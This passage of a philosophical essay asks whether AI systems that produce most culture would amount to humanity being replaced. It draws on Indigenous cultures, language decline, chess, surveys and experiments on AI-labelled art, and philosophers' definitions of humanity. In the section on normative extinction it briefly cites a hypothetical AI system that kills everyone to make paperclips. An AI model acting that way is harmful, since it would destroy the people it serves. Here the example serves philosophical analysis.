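Indigenous scholars have described their peoples' position in terms other than marginality, so it may be a poor guide to life alongside AI. Audra Simpson, an anthropologist from the Mohawk community of Kahnawà:ke, writes in *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014) about people who refuse Canadian or American citizenship because they belong to a nation older than either state. Calling them "marginal within modern states" treats them as a small part of Canada or the United States, which they dispute. In *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014), the Yellowknives Dene political theorist Glen Coulthard argues that Canada recognizes Indigenous cultures while keeping control of Indigenous land. If he is right, a flourishing art scene may even help keep people subordinate by making the state look generous.

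In *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012), the Unangax̂ scholar Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang object to people who use the language of decolonization for other causes and drop the demand for land. They weren't writing about AI, but a comparison with colonized peoples that mentions their art and leaves out their land could draw the same objection.

Conquest matters to the three tests because governments attacked what each one measures. Boarding schools took children from the people who would have taught them. From 1885 to 1951, Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremony of feasting and gift-giving on the Pacific coast. Losing their land and self-government took away most of these nations' power over what happened around them. Nobody does anything like this to people in the reference case. They lost their audience because others preferred something else, so they have no obvious claim to get it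 back, whereas a nation can demand land that a government took in breach of a treaty.

Some of those demands succeed. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that a large area of eastern Oklahoma was still a Muscogee (Creek) reservation for purposes of federal criminal law, because Congress had never abolished it. The treaties gave the Creek Nation influence over outsiders that didn't depend on their liking its art. Much of what has kept Indigenous cultures going, such as kinship and ties to particular places, also has little to do with an art market. A poetry circle whose members share only a dislike of AI text would have far less to hold it together.

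The comparison shows that people can keep creating for generations while surrounded by a more powerful culture. But it gives little evidence of how long they would do so if being human were all they had in common.

### Languages that retreat to home and ceremony

Linguists have studied for decades how a culture's language shrinks. *Language Vitality and Endangerment*, written by a group of experts for UNESCO in 2003, lists nine factors and grades most of them from 0 to 5. The factor closest to succession is transmission between generations, where a language gets a 5 if everyone from children upwards speaks it, a 3 if mainly parents and older people do, and a 1 if only a few great-grandparents remember it. Another factor is the range of situations in which people use the language, from every purpose down to a few occasions such as ceremonies. A third is whether they use it in new settings,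 including broadcasting and the internet.

The decline often reinforces itself. Parents who need the dominant language at work begin to speak it to their children, hoping to help them at school. The children grow up understanding the old language but rarely speaking it. Because few people use it to discuss new machines, laws or illnesses, it acquires few words for them, which gives the next generation of parents another reason to switch.

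Official support doesn't necessarily stop a language's decline. Irish is the first official language of Ireland, and most pupils there study it. In the 2022 census, nearly 1.9 million people said they could speak it, but only about 72,000 used it every day outside the education system. The sociolinguist Joshua Fishman argued in *Reversing Language Shift* (1991) that schools and broadcasters can do little for a language that families don't speak at home.

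Pennsylvania Dutch, a form of German, is growing despite having almost no official support. The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people, speak it at home and with their neighbours. They use an older German in worship and English at school and with outsiders. Their numbers double roughly every 20 years, mostly because they have large families and most of their children stay. Pennsylvania Dutch easily passes the test of succession, though it hardly affects how other Americans speak or think. Its survival also depends on restrictions. The Amish marry within the group, limit technology and end school at about 14, which makes it harder for a young person to leave.

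So a language can survive even if people speak it only at home, provided that children learn it there and need it for everyday life. Ceremonial use alone protects a language less, though it can keep a revival possible. For about 1,700 years hardly anyone grew up speaking Hebrew, but Jews prayed, studied and wrote in it, and from the 1880s enthusiasts turned it back into an everyday language. Revivals on this scale are extremely rare.

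If human art survived only at weddings and funerals, it would be like a language used only in ceremonies. People might sing the old songs well but have no songs of their own about anything that had happened since. The loss would affect shared meaning as well as entertainment, because people would need machine-made words and stories to discuss whatever was new in their lives.

### Chess and Go

Optimists usually point to chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no human can now compete with the best programs. Yet Chess.com, the largest online chess site, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Machines clearly haven't put people off the game, although many people who open an account soon stop playing, and some of the growth came from the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*.

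The figures for Go come from a 2016 survey by the International Go Federation, which counted about 46 million people who knew how to play and about 20 million who were playing. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that same year, so the survey can't show how his defeat affected the game. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the top player, there was an opponent nobody could defeat.

Chess passes the test of succession. Gukesh Dommaraju became world champion in 2024 at 18, and his coach reportedly kept him away from chess programs early in his training. Chess passes the test of standards only in part. Players decide who is champion, and their federation bans computer help during games, but commentators and players now use programs to judge whether a move was good. Programs can improve without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play better than the strongest existing program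 without studying any human games. People still get nearly all the attention in chess, but they have much less influence on how the best chess is played.

Players can accept this because a chess game isn't supposed to change anything beyond the board. The rules define winning, and spectators come to see which person wins. The same is true of sport and partly true of concerts and theatre, so chess gives some reason to expect live performance to survive. It is weaker evidence about essays and stock photographs, which readers and buyers can separate from whoever made them.

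Games are also unusual in having a fixed goal. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts problems like Go, where AI can guide people towards strategies that score well, with open-ended ones, where progress means discovering new things to aim for. Politics is mostly open-ended, so no program can settle how people should treat animals by playing against itself.

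Separating human politics from machine politics would also be harder than it is in chess. An arbiter can search a chess player for a hidden phone, and a debating club could search its members too. A chess player loses nothing when two programs play a better game elsewhere. But if AI systems wrote most of the arguments that voters heard, the club's members could lose a vote because the AI arguments were more persuasive, and they would have to live under the resulting laws.

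### What people say they want

A niche for human art needs people who want it, and many people in surveys do. In the Deezer-Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries in November 2026, Wendel reports that 80% wanted labels on AI music, including music made only partly with AI. Sixty percent would keep fully AI-generated tracks out of the main charts. The previous edition's figure was 52%, according to VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams* (2026). More than half found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to create a whole track with little human involvement, but 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering one.

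Attitudes differ between countries and can change quickly. In Brazil, 61% called AI a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% overall. In the United States, that share fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%.

People can want AI music labelled without wanting human music instead. Some probably want labels for the same reason they want ingredients listed on food they are happy to eat. Only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI tracks. In Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (2026), 43% said they would skip such a track without listening, yet 61% told the same pollsters they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity, so some people must have said both.

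Survey questions about money have a similar weakness. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work, but they didn't have to spend anything. Reuters' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* reports that from December 2026 Deezer users will be able to remove fully AI-generated songs from their search results. The number who do so may be better evidence of demand than survey answers. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, also told Reuters that people replay AI songs they like as they would any others, but feel much less attached to AI artists. If that is right, musicians with devoted fans have better prospects than those who make background music.

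### What happens when only the label changes

Experiments can separate people's liking for a work from their liking for its maker by showing everyone the same work under different labels. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set of these, with 16 experiments on creative writing and 27,491 participants. Participants rated a text lower if they believed an AI model had written it or helped write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. People seemed to find the writing less authentic.

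An effect of this size is easy to miss. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories, labeled as written by a human or by an AI, and found that the label did not reliably affect how much readers liked the story. But the average rating was about 4% lower under the AI label, which is not far from 6.2%, and Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect small effects. The label did strongly affect how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They typically guessed 148 minutes when they thought a person had written it and 6 minutes when they thought an AI had.

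The difference may reflect a bonus for human work more than a penalty for AI. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), people liked music more when it was labelled a soundtrack, but rated AI-labelled and unlabelled music about the same. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found a bias towards human-labelled text in both people and AI models, which were asked which of two texts better matched a literary style. People chose the AI-written text 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped, and the bias was even larger in a group of 13 AI models. AI systems that select what people read might therefore favour texts labelled as human-written, unless their owners instruct them otherwise.

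Artists in a niche can live from their work only if customers will pay at least as much for it as for AI work. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested this with 654 Americans, who all read the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of them believed that Brown had written it. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. People who knew that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, but they offered practically the same amount of money and work and spent almost as much time reading.

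Even the 36.6% who said they would pay more for human writing offered about as much for the ending of the AI-labelled story, though they rated the story half a standard deviation lower. However, they had all already begun the story, and wanting to know how it ends may outweigh any doubts about the author. The experiment can't show whether they would have chosen it in a shop.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market for computer games. Human designers gave instructions to an AI coding agent over three rounds and could test the game between rounds. For the machine-designed games, one AI model wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent, with no testing. Buyers then stated how much they would pay to play the new game for at least a minute instead of a basic version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the machine-designed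 games and 37 cents for those by amateurs. Creative professionals did better than the amateurs but worse than the AI model.

Across the studies, buyers who didn't know who had designed each game offered 6.8 cents more for the machine's games than for the human-designed ones, and buyers who did know offered 6.0 cents more. The gap between the two groups is well within chance. Knowing that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their results extend to music and books, where a few stars earn most of the money. They also think buyers might care more about a designer they know.

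Neither experiment sold anything that a buyer could keep. *Valuing AI Art* (Heinrich, 2026) registered auctions for that summer that are closer to an ordinary art market, since people bid on artworks and on mugs printed with poems, with or without knowing whether a person or an AI made them. On current evidence, human makers have good reason to expect slightly better reviews, but much less reason to expect higher prices.

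Labels also work only if people see and believe them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures came from a person or an AI. The median participant got 60% right. Participants believed their own favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time, while other participants believed this of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. Among people with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% of favourites were AI-made. In every opinion group, at least a third of participants chose an AI picture as their favourite and thought a person had made it.

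Someone who wants to support human artists may therefore buy machine-made work by mistake. In the US, the Indian Arts and Crafts Act of 1990 protects one niche from a similar problem by making it illegal to sell goods in a way that falsely suggests Native Americans made them. A law like this for human art would be harder to enforce because it would have to define how much machine help a song can have and still count as human-made.

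### A model in which light users of AI can win

Besides having customers, a niche might survive because it produces something that the surrounding culture later needs. Zhong and colleagues explore this with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many imaginary people follow simple rules. Some use AI as a complement, taking suggestions but doing most of the work themselves. Others use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the result.

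Each person has a skill, measured by a single number. In every generation, people look for the most skilled person they can learn from and end up with a new skill of their own:

> New skill is drawn from Gumbel(z − α, β)

Here z is the skill of the best person, α is how far learners typically fall short of her, and β is how widely their results vary. The Gumbel distribution has a long upper tail, so if α is large compared with β, most learners do worse than her and a few do better. On average, a learner reaches z − α + 0.58β, and the best of N learners reaches z − α + β(ln N + 0.58).

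Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both the typical shortfall and the variation. In their main comparison, complementary use cuts the shortfall by 20% and the variation by 5%, while substitution halves both. The table applies these percentages to invented starting values of α = 7 and β = 1, with 1,000 learners. Its last two columns compare the new generation with the best person of the previous one.

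| | Shortfall (α) | Variation (β) | Average learner | Best learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 7 | 1 | −6.4 | +0.5 |
| AI as a complement | 5.6 | 0.95 | −5.1 | +1.5 |
| AI as a substitute | 3.5 | 0.5 | −3.2 | +0.2 |

A person choosing for herself does best by letting AI do the work, because the average person who uses AI as a substitute ends up 1.9 points ahead of the average person who uses it as a complement. But the next generation learns from the best person, who improves by 1.5 points per generation with complementary use and only 0.2 with substitution. In the simulations, which began with 10% of people using AI, substitution led at first, but complementary use overtook it after 18 generations.

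People in the model also copy the AI habits of those who are doing better. If everyone mixes freely, substitution spreads to the whole population before the slower benefit of variety appears. If people mainly copy members of their own group, a group of complementary users can have time to pull ahead, and outsiders then begin to copy it. In one run with 1,000 people in three groups, this happened when 85% of contacts were within the group. In a wider set of runs with different settings, complementary use took over only when that share was above about 90%.

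In the model, niches could preserve variety that everyone else has given up, but a niche may find it hard to pass the tests of standards and reach together. Its members need to ignore most of what outsiders do, or they will adopt outsiders' habits, but they also need enough contact for outsiders to notice their success. The Amish have managed to ignore most of what outsiders do, but they hardly try to make outsiders notice their success.

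Zhong and colleagues' conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions. They say that their model, like the older model of cultural evolution it builds on, lacks strong empirical support. They assume a single AI system whose effects never change, although developers could train future systems to give more varied answers. They also assume that people can measure and compare skill, which suits boat-building better than poetry. Outsiders may not agree that a niche's poetry is better, and so may never copy it.

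The model's most important assumption for the reference case is that improvement comes only from people. In the model, AI affects how well people learn from one another but never discovers anything itself. In the reference case, however, machines start 99 of every 100 ideas and styles that spread. If machines can supply new variety, the surrounding culture doesn't need the niche's variety to keep developing, and the niche loses the advantage that lets it spread in the model.

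### What niches preserve

A good niche preserves skills that people can learn only from other people, such as how to hold a bow or time a joke. It also preserves much of the pleasure of making things. In the games experiment, 87.5% of designers at least moderately enjoyed the work, and 92.1% would have paid something to do it. Competition from AI may reduce that pleasure somewhat. After watching the AI design a game, people made games that buyers rated as more creative, but took slightly less pride in them.

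Niches are worse at preserving jobs. If customers won't pay extra for human work and no quota reserves a place for it, many niches will consist of people who earn their living another way. They may still do excellent work, but a novelist with two free evenings a week will write fewer novels, and people without savings or spare time will find it harder to write any.

A niche is least able to guarantee influence. An Irish-speaking family can raise its children in Irish and still depend on English for most of what it reads about medicine or the law. Similarly, members of a human-only writing circle may agree on what makes a good marriage or a fair wage, while their employers, doctors and neighbours get their ideas from machines.

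A niche can pass all three tests and still leave people with little influence on the wider culture. Suppose that human art in the reference case has plenty of young artists and its own critics, and that one in a hundred of the new styles people adopt still begins there. Human culture is alive, because its styles can still spread beyond the niche. But if people contribute nothing to the other ninety-nine, their share of influence is only 1%. That could satisfy someone who wants people to go on making and enjoying art, but not someone who wants them to help decide how everyone lives.

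## What would have to be lost for humanity to count as replaced

Everyone in the reference case is alive, and people make more art than their ancestors did. If AI has nevertheless replaced humanity, humanity has lost something other than its members. What that is depends on the meaning of "humanity", a word that philosophers who write about human extinction use in several ways.

### Four things people mean by replacement

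People who talk of AI replacing humanity may mean any of four things:

- Extinction: the last human dies.
- Replacement of a population: other beings come to live where a group of people used to live.
- Replacement in a role: others do what a group used to do.
- Loss of power: a group can no longer get what it wants or stop what it opposes.

Extinction ends every role and power that people have, but it needn't involve replacement, since an asteroid could kill everyone and leave nothing in their place. A population can also disappear from a place without dying out. The Norse vanished from Greenland in the fifteenth century and Inuit later lived in the same fjords, but many Norse people still lived in Iceland and Norway. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for people, many of them women, who did calculations by hand. Machines took over the job and the name,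 and the people did other things. Losing a role is also different from losing power. Enslaved people in the American South grew most of the country's cotton but had almost no power. A rich family that hires a cook gives up a role but can take it back whenever it likes.

In the reference case, humanity has not died out and people still live where they always did. Machines have taken over most of the work of making culture, so people have lost much of that role. Whether they have also lost power depends on whether they could change or stop what the machines make if they wanted to, which the table doesn't show. Influence share is not enough to determine this, because it measures only the changes people made.

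Losing a role can reduce a population. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960, because farmers and carriers had bred them for work that tractors and trucks took over. But people don't have children to meet a demand for songs, so there is no similar reason for the human population to fall when AI starts composing.

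The distinction also affects which objections to extinction apply. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Some philosophers, including Torres, think extinction would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths on the way. Others think the absence of people afterwards would be a further loss. Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, lists singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes among the things that would end with the human race. None of these ends in the reference case, and nobody suffers or dies early because of the change, so the reasons for fearing extinction don't automatically apply to it.

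In the reference case, the only clear replacement is in a role, that of producing most art, ideas and discourse. Concluding that humanity itself has been replaced requires either an argument that this role is special or a definition of humanity under which humanity ends when it loses the role.

### Humanity as all living humans

In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns begins with a dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings taken together. On this definition, humanity goes extinct when the last human dies. She compares it to a forest, which lasts only if new trees grow as old ones die. Hardly anyone alive in 1900 is alive now, but humanity has survived because other people took their places.

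Finneron-Burns then describes cases in which people remain but we may hesitate to say humanity has survived. In one, Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but will never rebuild the population. She thinks humanity is over in this case even though humans aren't extinct, and she doubts that anyone worried about extinction would be comforted to hear that a few happy people survived. Even the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines humanity very broadly, regards a future with a small and miserable human population as an existential catastrophe. Finneron-Burns admits that it's unclear how many people would be enough, just as it's unclear how many grains of sand make a heap.

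In Last Man Standing, nearly everyone has died and the two survivors have no prospects, so we may recoil from this without believing that two people are too few to be humanity. The case still suggests that people who want humanity to survive usually want more than for somebody to be alive.

In the Stupid Virus thought experiment, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. People are still *Homo sapiens*, but they can't use complex language, make art or discover anything. Finneron-Burns thinks many would say that humanity had not survived, because humanity includes some human abilities as well as human bodies. She also mentions a version in which people lose their intelligence because they depend so heavily on technology.

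That version is the closest of her cases to a world of machine-made culture, and we can compare the two by imagining that the machines stop. People in the reference case would presumably go on making as many works as they do now. They might miss the machines badly, but they would still have a living culture. The victims of the virus would have nothing to continue with. People in the reference case have therefore kept the abilities that the virus destroys, and will keep them as long as newcomers go on learning the crafts.

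Hell on Earth is a world where everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would again say humanity had not survived, since nobody flourishes. This is harder to accept, because a rebel who tried to overthrow that government could sensibly say she was trying to save humanity, which she couldn't do if it had already ended. It seems better to say that humanity has survived but lost most of what makes its survival good.

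Finneron-Burns sees the same ambiguity in the work of another philosopher, Johann Frick, who argues that we have reason to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state. It isn't clear whether humanity without flourishing would cease to exist or only lose its value. Cultural authorship raises the same question. If it is part of what humanity is, people who lose enough of it stop being humanity in the full sense. If it is one of the things that make humanity valuable, people in the reference case are still humanity and have not been replaced, though they have lost something worth having.

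### Humanity as capacities and achievements

Human bodies alone do not seem to be enough, so one could define humanity by what people can do and have done. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) discusses two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that there would be more happy lives, and the other, which he develops, is that humanity is valuable for its own sake. The capacities he has in mind include language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music, science and a sense of history.

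Finneron-Burns takes a case from the same article that illustrates why Frick thinks a sense of history matters. Human generations follow one another, but none knows that any earlier one existed, so each must start from scratch. Each might have songs, laws and happy families. Frick says that the species survives but that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost".

People in the reference case know about earlier generations. But some centuries later, children could be learning all their stories and songs from machines and none from their parents. They might know their ancestors better than we know ours, because the machines keep good records, yet no human would have handed any of it on to them. Frick's generations lack both the knowledge of the past and the people who pass it on, so his case can't show whether losing only the people would matter.

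Derek Parfit described another view of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he asked why a war that killed everyone would be so much worse than one that killed 99% of people. He wrote that some people care little about total happiness and care instead about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called ideal goods: the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a just worldwide community. In their view, the end of mankind would be extremely bad because the highest achievements in these areas are still to come.

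Parfit was explaining why extinction would be bad, not defining humanity, and the passage Finneron-Burns quotes doesn't consider machines that could carry on the work. If only the achievements matter, the reference case may be good for the sciences and the arts. Moral progress is different because, although a machine could draft fair laws, a just community of people exists only if its members treat one another justly, which nobody else can do for them.

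Finneron-Burns's last case tests whether achievements are enough for humanity to survive. In one version, everyone's mind moves from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's processes and keeps its memories, skills, values and consciousness. In the other, AI systems become conscious without ever having been human. In both, the machines discover things, make music and have emotions, and may live longer than people do, but no *Homo sapiens* is left. Humanity has still survived if it consists of capacities and achievements.

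Bostrom accepts this result. In a 2013 article he defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life and argued that the biological idea of a species doesn't match what we have reason to value. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, but he would extend the word "humanity" to any new moral agents we create. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill also include descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they aren't biological.

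These definitions would count different machines as part of humanity. A very capable system that planned well but cared nothing for moral reasons could qualify under Bostrom's definition but not under Ord's. If moral status requires consciousness, an unconscious system would not qualify under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, however well it behaved.

Torres draws out a consequence of Bostrom's wording, which counts Earth-originating intelligent life as humanity. Suppose human extinction means that some part of humanity existed at one time and none exists later. If an AI system kills every person, the system itself is still Earth-originating intelligent life, so human extinction has not occurred. Bostrom could still call the outcome a catastrophe. According to Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Bostrom's definition of existential risk also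 covers anything that would permanently and drastically destroy such life's potential for desirable development.

Still, a listener might easily misunderstand someone who used "humanity" in this way. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) warns that two people can both oppose human extinction yet want opposite things, because one wants to preserve our species and the other would accept, or even welcome, a different one in its place.

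If the broad definitions count machines as part of humanity, then in the reference case humanity makes all one billion works a year, and the human shares of output, attention and influence are all 100%. By these definitions there has been no marginalization, because those who gained the influence are also "us". But a novelist who has lost her readers to a machine can still object that *Homo sapiens* has lost influence, however "humanity" is defined.

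### Could a machine be one of us?

Sauchelli approaches the question by asking what kind of thing each of us is. Animalists think we are biological organisms, so on their view no non-biological AI system could be one of us, however intelligent. Others think we are minds, which normally depend on a brain but might not have to. On this view, some AI systems might count as one of us if consciousness and the other mental states that make us who we are could exist in a computer. Sauchelli doubts that current systems do, mainly because no one has shown that consciousness like ours is possible without biology.

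In a related case, Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage gradually turns our biological descendants into a new species. They still understand and appreciate most of our culture, speak some of our languages and improve on our technology. Sauchelli suspects that at least some people in the debate would deny that we had gone extinct. Part of the reason is that these descendants can enjoy what we made and take it further. This condition concerns what they can do with the culture, not how much of it they make, so people in the reference case easily meet it.

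On another view, humanity can fail to survive while people live on. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), which Sauchelli cites, counts extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as ways for humanity not to survive. Only loss of autonomy could apply to the reference case. People there seem autonomous as individuals, since they choose what to read and whether to write, but they may not be autonomous collectively if they can no longer steer the culture that forms their choices. Much depends on whether they could still steer it if they tried, which is the question about power that the table leaves open.

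### Williams on the human prejudice

Finneron-Burns defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing" and rejects definitions under which machines could take humanity's place. On her definition, humanity ends in all four of her cases: Last Man Standing, the Stupid Virus, Hell on Earth and the world of uploaded minds. In the uploaded world, the machines may have plenty of culture, but there are no human bodies.

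She accepts that she has to explain why bodies matter if machines can do everything that people valued themselves for. Her explanation relies on Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). It can matter to us that humans rather than robots write symphonies, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even though it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe.

Williams thought that the universe has no point of view, so its indifference can't show that we are wrong to care. In one of his examples, Earth is visited by kind and reasonable aliens who are much better than people at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they plan to painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams asks whether we should join the aliens on principle, because their way is better. He suggests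 that the only question left then is which side we are on.

An obvious objection is that racists and nationalists also appeal to kinship. Someone who cared only that white people wrote the symphonies would have no good reason for caring about that. Williams replied that racists have usually felt they had to support their preference with false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" works as a reason without such support. People do talk this way, but perhaps only because hardly anyone has had to defend the preference for humans, since until recently only humans composed music.

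Sauchelli makes a similar objection to Finneron-Burns. If kinship is to guide decisions such as which policies to adopt, we need a strong reason why it should matter to us, beyond the fact that it does. A partial answer is that similar bodies bring similar experiences, which many readers and listeners want an author to have had. But this supports preferring some human works over others at least as much as it supports favoring humanity as a whole, and it matters little for a proof in number theory.

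Even if Williams is right, we can't work out from kinship how much of a culture has to be human. A supporter of a small-town football club wants her town to have a team, and may not mind that bigger clubs win everything. People could likewise want humans to go on writing symphonies without minding that machines write most of them. Williams's aliens are closer to the reference case than the uploaded minds are, since they change people's culture and leave the people alive. But the aliens rule over people and decide what they may keep, while in the reference case nobody has taken away any custom or art form.

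### Normative extinction

One of the terms in this literature seems made for a loss that leaves somebody behind. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes three kinds of extinction by what comes afterwards:

- Terminal extinction: our species dies out forever.
- Final extinction: our species dies out forever and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction: we have successors, but they lack something they ought to have.

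Consciousness is the main example of what successors might lack. Torres describes a world whose inhabitants play music, write poetry and support sports teams exactly as we do, but feel nothing. Many people would say such a world has no value. Torres also considers an AI system that kills everyone to make paperclips. This would be terminal extinction because humans would be gone, but it wouldn't be final extinction because the system would remain. It would also be normative extinction, because a paperclip maker lacks what a worthy successor would have.

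The term doesn't quite fit the reference case, even though machines there have taken over most of the culture and may well feel nothing. Torres describes a successor as anything that "succeeds or comes after us", but people in the reference case still exist, and machines have succeeded them only in a role. Torres does allow that a new species might live alongside humans, so coexistence may not rule out succession. Even so, in the examples of normative extinction, humans have disappeared and only the successors remain.

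Torres's definition also fits poorly if we instead treat our own great-grandchildren as the successors and say that they lack cultural authorship. The definition concerns a missing attribute or capacity, and these descendants can write, paint and compose as well as anyone before them. They lack influence on other people, which depends on what others read and hear. The term would fit much better if they had lost the ability itself, as in the version of the Stupid Virus where technology makes people stupid.

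Whether the term "normative extinction" applies also depends on what the speaker thinks successors ought to have. Someone who uses it for the reference case is asserting that authorship is essential, and still has to give a reason.

### The definitions applied to the reference case

The table gives the verdict on each definition, including two from remarks about what matters in humanity's survival. The last row contains a definition that none of these philosophers proposes but that a claim of replacement might require.

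| What humanity is | Does it survive in the reference case? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All living humans | Yes | The population is safe |
| Generations that know of one another (from Frick) | Yes | People still know and learn from their ancestors |
| The sciences, the arts and moral progress (from Parfit) | Yes | All three can continue, with or without machines |
| Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Yes | People qualify, and machines may too |
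| Beings that respond to moral reasons (Ord) | Yes | People still do |
| *Homo sapiens* and descendants of comparable moral status (Greaves and MacAskill) | Yes | *Homo sapiens* is still there |
| People who have kept their autonomy (from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) | Unclear | They choose freely one by one but may not be able to steer their culture |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | Unclear, probably yes | They have all four if making some culture is enough |
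| The main makers of culture | No | Machines make 99.8% of new works |

Under most of the definitions, humanity survives in the reference case because the people are still there, with their abilities intact. The definitions differ sharply on uploaded minds, but philosophers can reach this conclusion whether or not they count machines as part of humanity.

Finneron-Burns's definition is the most relevant to the dispute because it requires humans to have culture. But she doesn't say how much of the culture around them must be theirs. "Having culture" could mean at least three things: understanding and enjoying the culture they live in, making some of it, or making or at least influencing most of it. People in the reference case have culture in the first two senses but not the third.

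Her own cases favour the more lenient readings. Last Man Standing counts as the end of humanity partly because so few people couldn't keep culture developing, and the Stupid Virus because its victims can't create. Both cases concern the ability to create culture. She also imagines a critic who wants human bodies to create culture, which suggests that enjoying machine-made works wouldn't be enough. But 2 million human works a year would satisfy that critic, unless the critic also cared what share of all works they made up. None of the four cases describes people who still create while something else creates far more, so the definition doesn't settle the reference case.

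Adding a threshold, such as requiring humans to be responsible for at least half of all cultural change, would be arbitrary. It would also make humanity's existence depend on things that don't happen to any human. Suppose people in a world without AI found and translated an enormous alien library, and enjoyed it so much that nearly every new idea and style came from it, though they still wrote as many books of their own as before. Under the threshold, humanity would end some time after the discovery, and would begin again if the library burned down and people forgot what was in it. It is more natural to say that humanity existed throughout and that its position changed twice.

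A king stops being king when another man takes his throne, but he remains the same man. Someone who thinks that humanity has been replaced could argue that being human depends on holding a position, as being king does. They would have to show that being the main author of culture is what makes people human, rather than a role people held while nobody else could do the work.

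## The argument that losing cultural authorship is replacement

Anyone who concludes that AI has replaced humanity in the reference case has to connect the loss of a role with the loss of humanity itself. The argument below for that connection is a reconstruction, because people who talk of replacement rarely state their premises.

1. Part of what it is for humanity to continue is that humans make the culture they live in.
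2. In the reference case, humans no longer make the culture they live in.
3. Something else makes it.
4. When something else takes over a role that is part of what a thing is, it replaces that thing, even if the thing's members survive.
5. So in the reference case, something else has replaced humanity.

The conclusion follows only if "make the culture they live in" means the same thing in the first two premises, and it is hard to give the phrase one meaning that fits both.

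### Is authorship essential to humanity or only valuable?

People live by laws, stories and tools that earlier people invented and later people altered, whereas beavers build much the same dams as their ancestors did. Farrell and colleagues suggest that this capacity to learn from other people's experience may be the secret of our species' evolutionary success. Humanity therefore continues through a shared tradition as well as through biological descent, and the tradition could end while people lived on, if they stopped adding to it and only took in what AI produced.

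One can accept all this and still deny that humanity exists only while people make culture. The philosopher Michael Thompson points out that statements about a kind of living thing, such as "the cat has four legs", are true even though some cats have three. A three-legged cat lacks something that cats normally have, but it is still a cat. Similarly, bees make honey, but a colony that a beekeeper feeds on sugar syrup is still a colony of bees. If "humans make culture" is true in this way, a humanity that stopped making culture would lack part of normal human life but would still be humanity.

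A defender of the first premise can reply that a tradition is like a conversation, which consists of nothing but people talking, whereas a cat that loses a leg still has the rest of its body. If "humanity" means the tradition, as it seems to in phrases like "the story of humanity", then humanity needs people to keep contributing. The reply is fair, but it doesn't establish how much they have to contribute. Guests who keep talking quietly are still having a conversation, even if the radio is much louder than they are.

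Someone who rejects the first premise, that authorship is essential, can still think its loss in the reference case would be very bad. A pianist who loses the use of her hands is still the same person, but she may mind the loss more than almost anything else that could happen to her.

### How much culture people have to make

"Humans make the culture they live in" is ambiguous in the same way as Finneron-Burns's requirement that humans have culture. If it means that humans make some of their culture, the second premise is false. If it means that they make most of it, the second premise is true, but the first then implies that humanity would end once people made only a minority of their culture, which few people would accept without further argument.

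A defender could look for a level in between. Half would be an arbitrary choice, because a fall in the human share of influence from 51% to 49% doesn't change a culture the way losing a majority changes an election. A better choice is the level at which people become marginal, because the culture would be nearly the same without their contributions and they could no longer be said to have made it.

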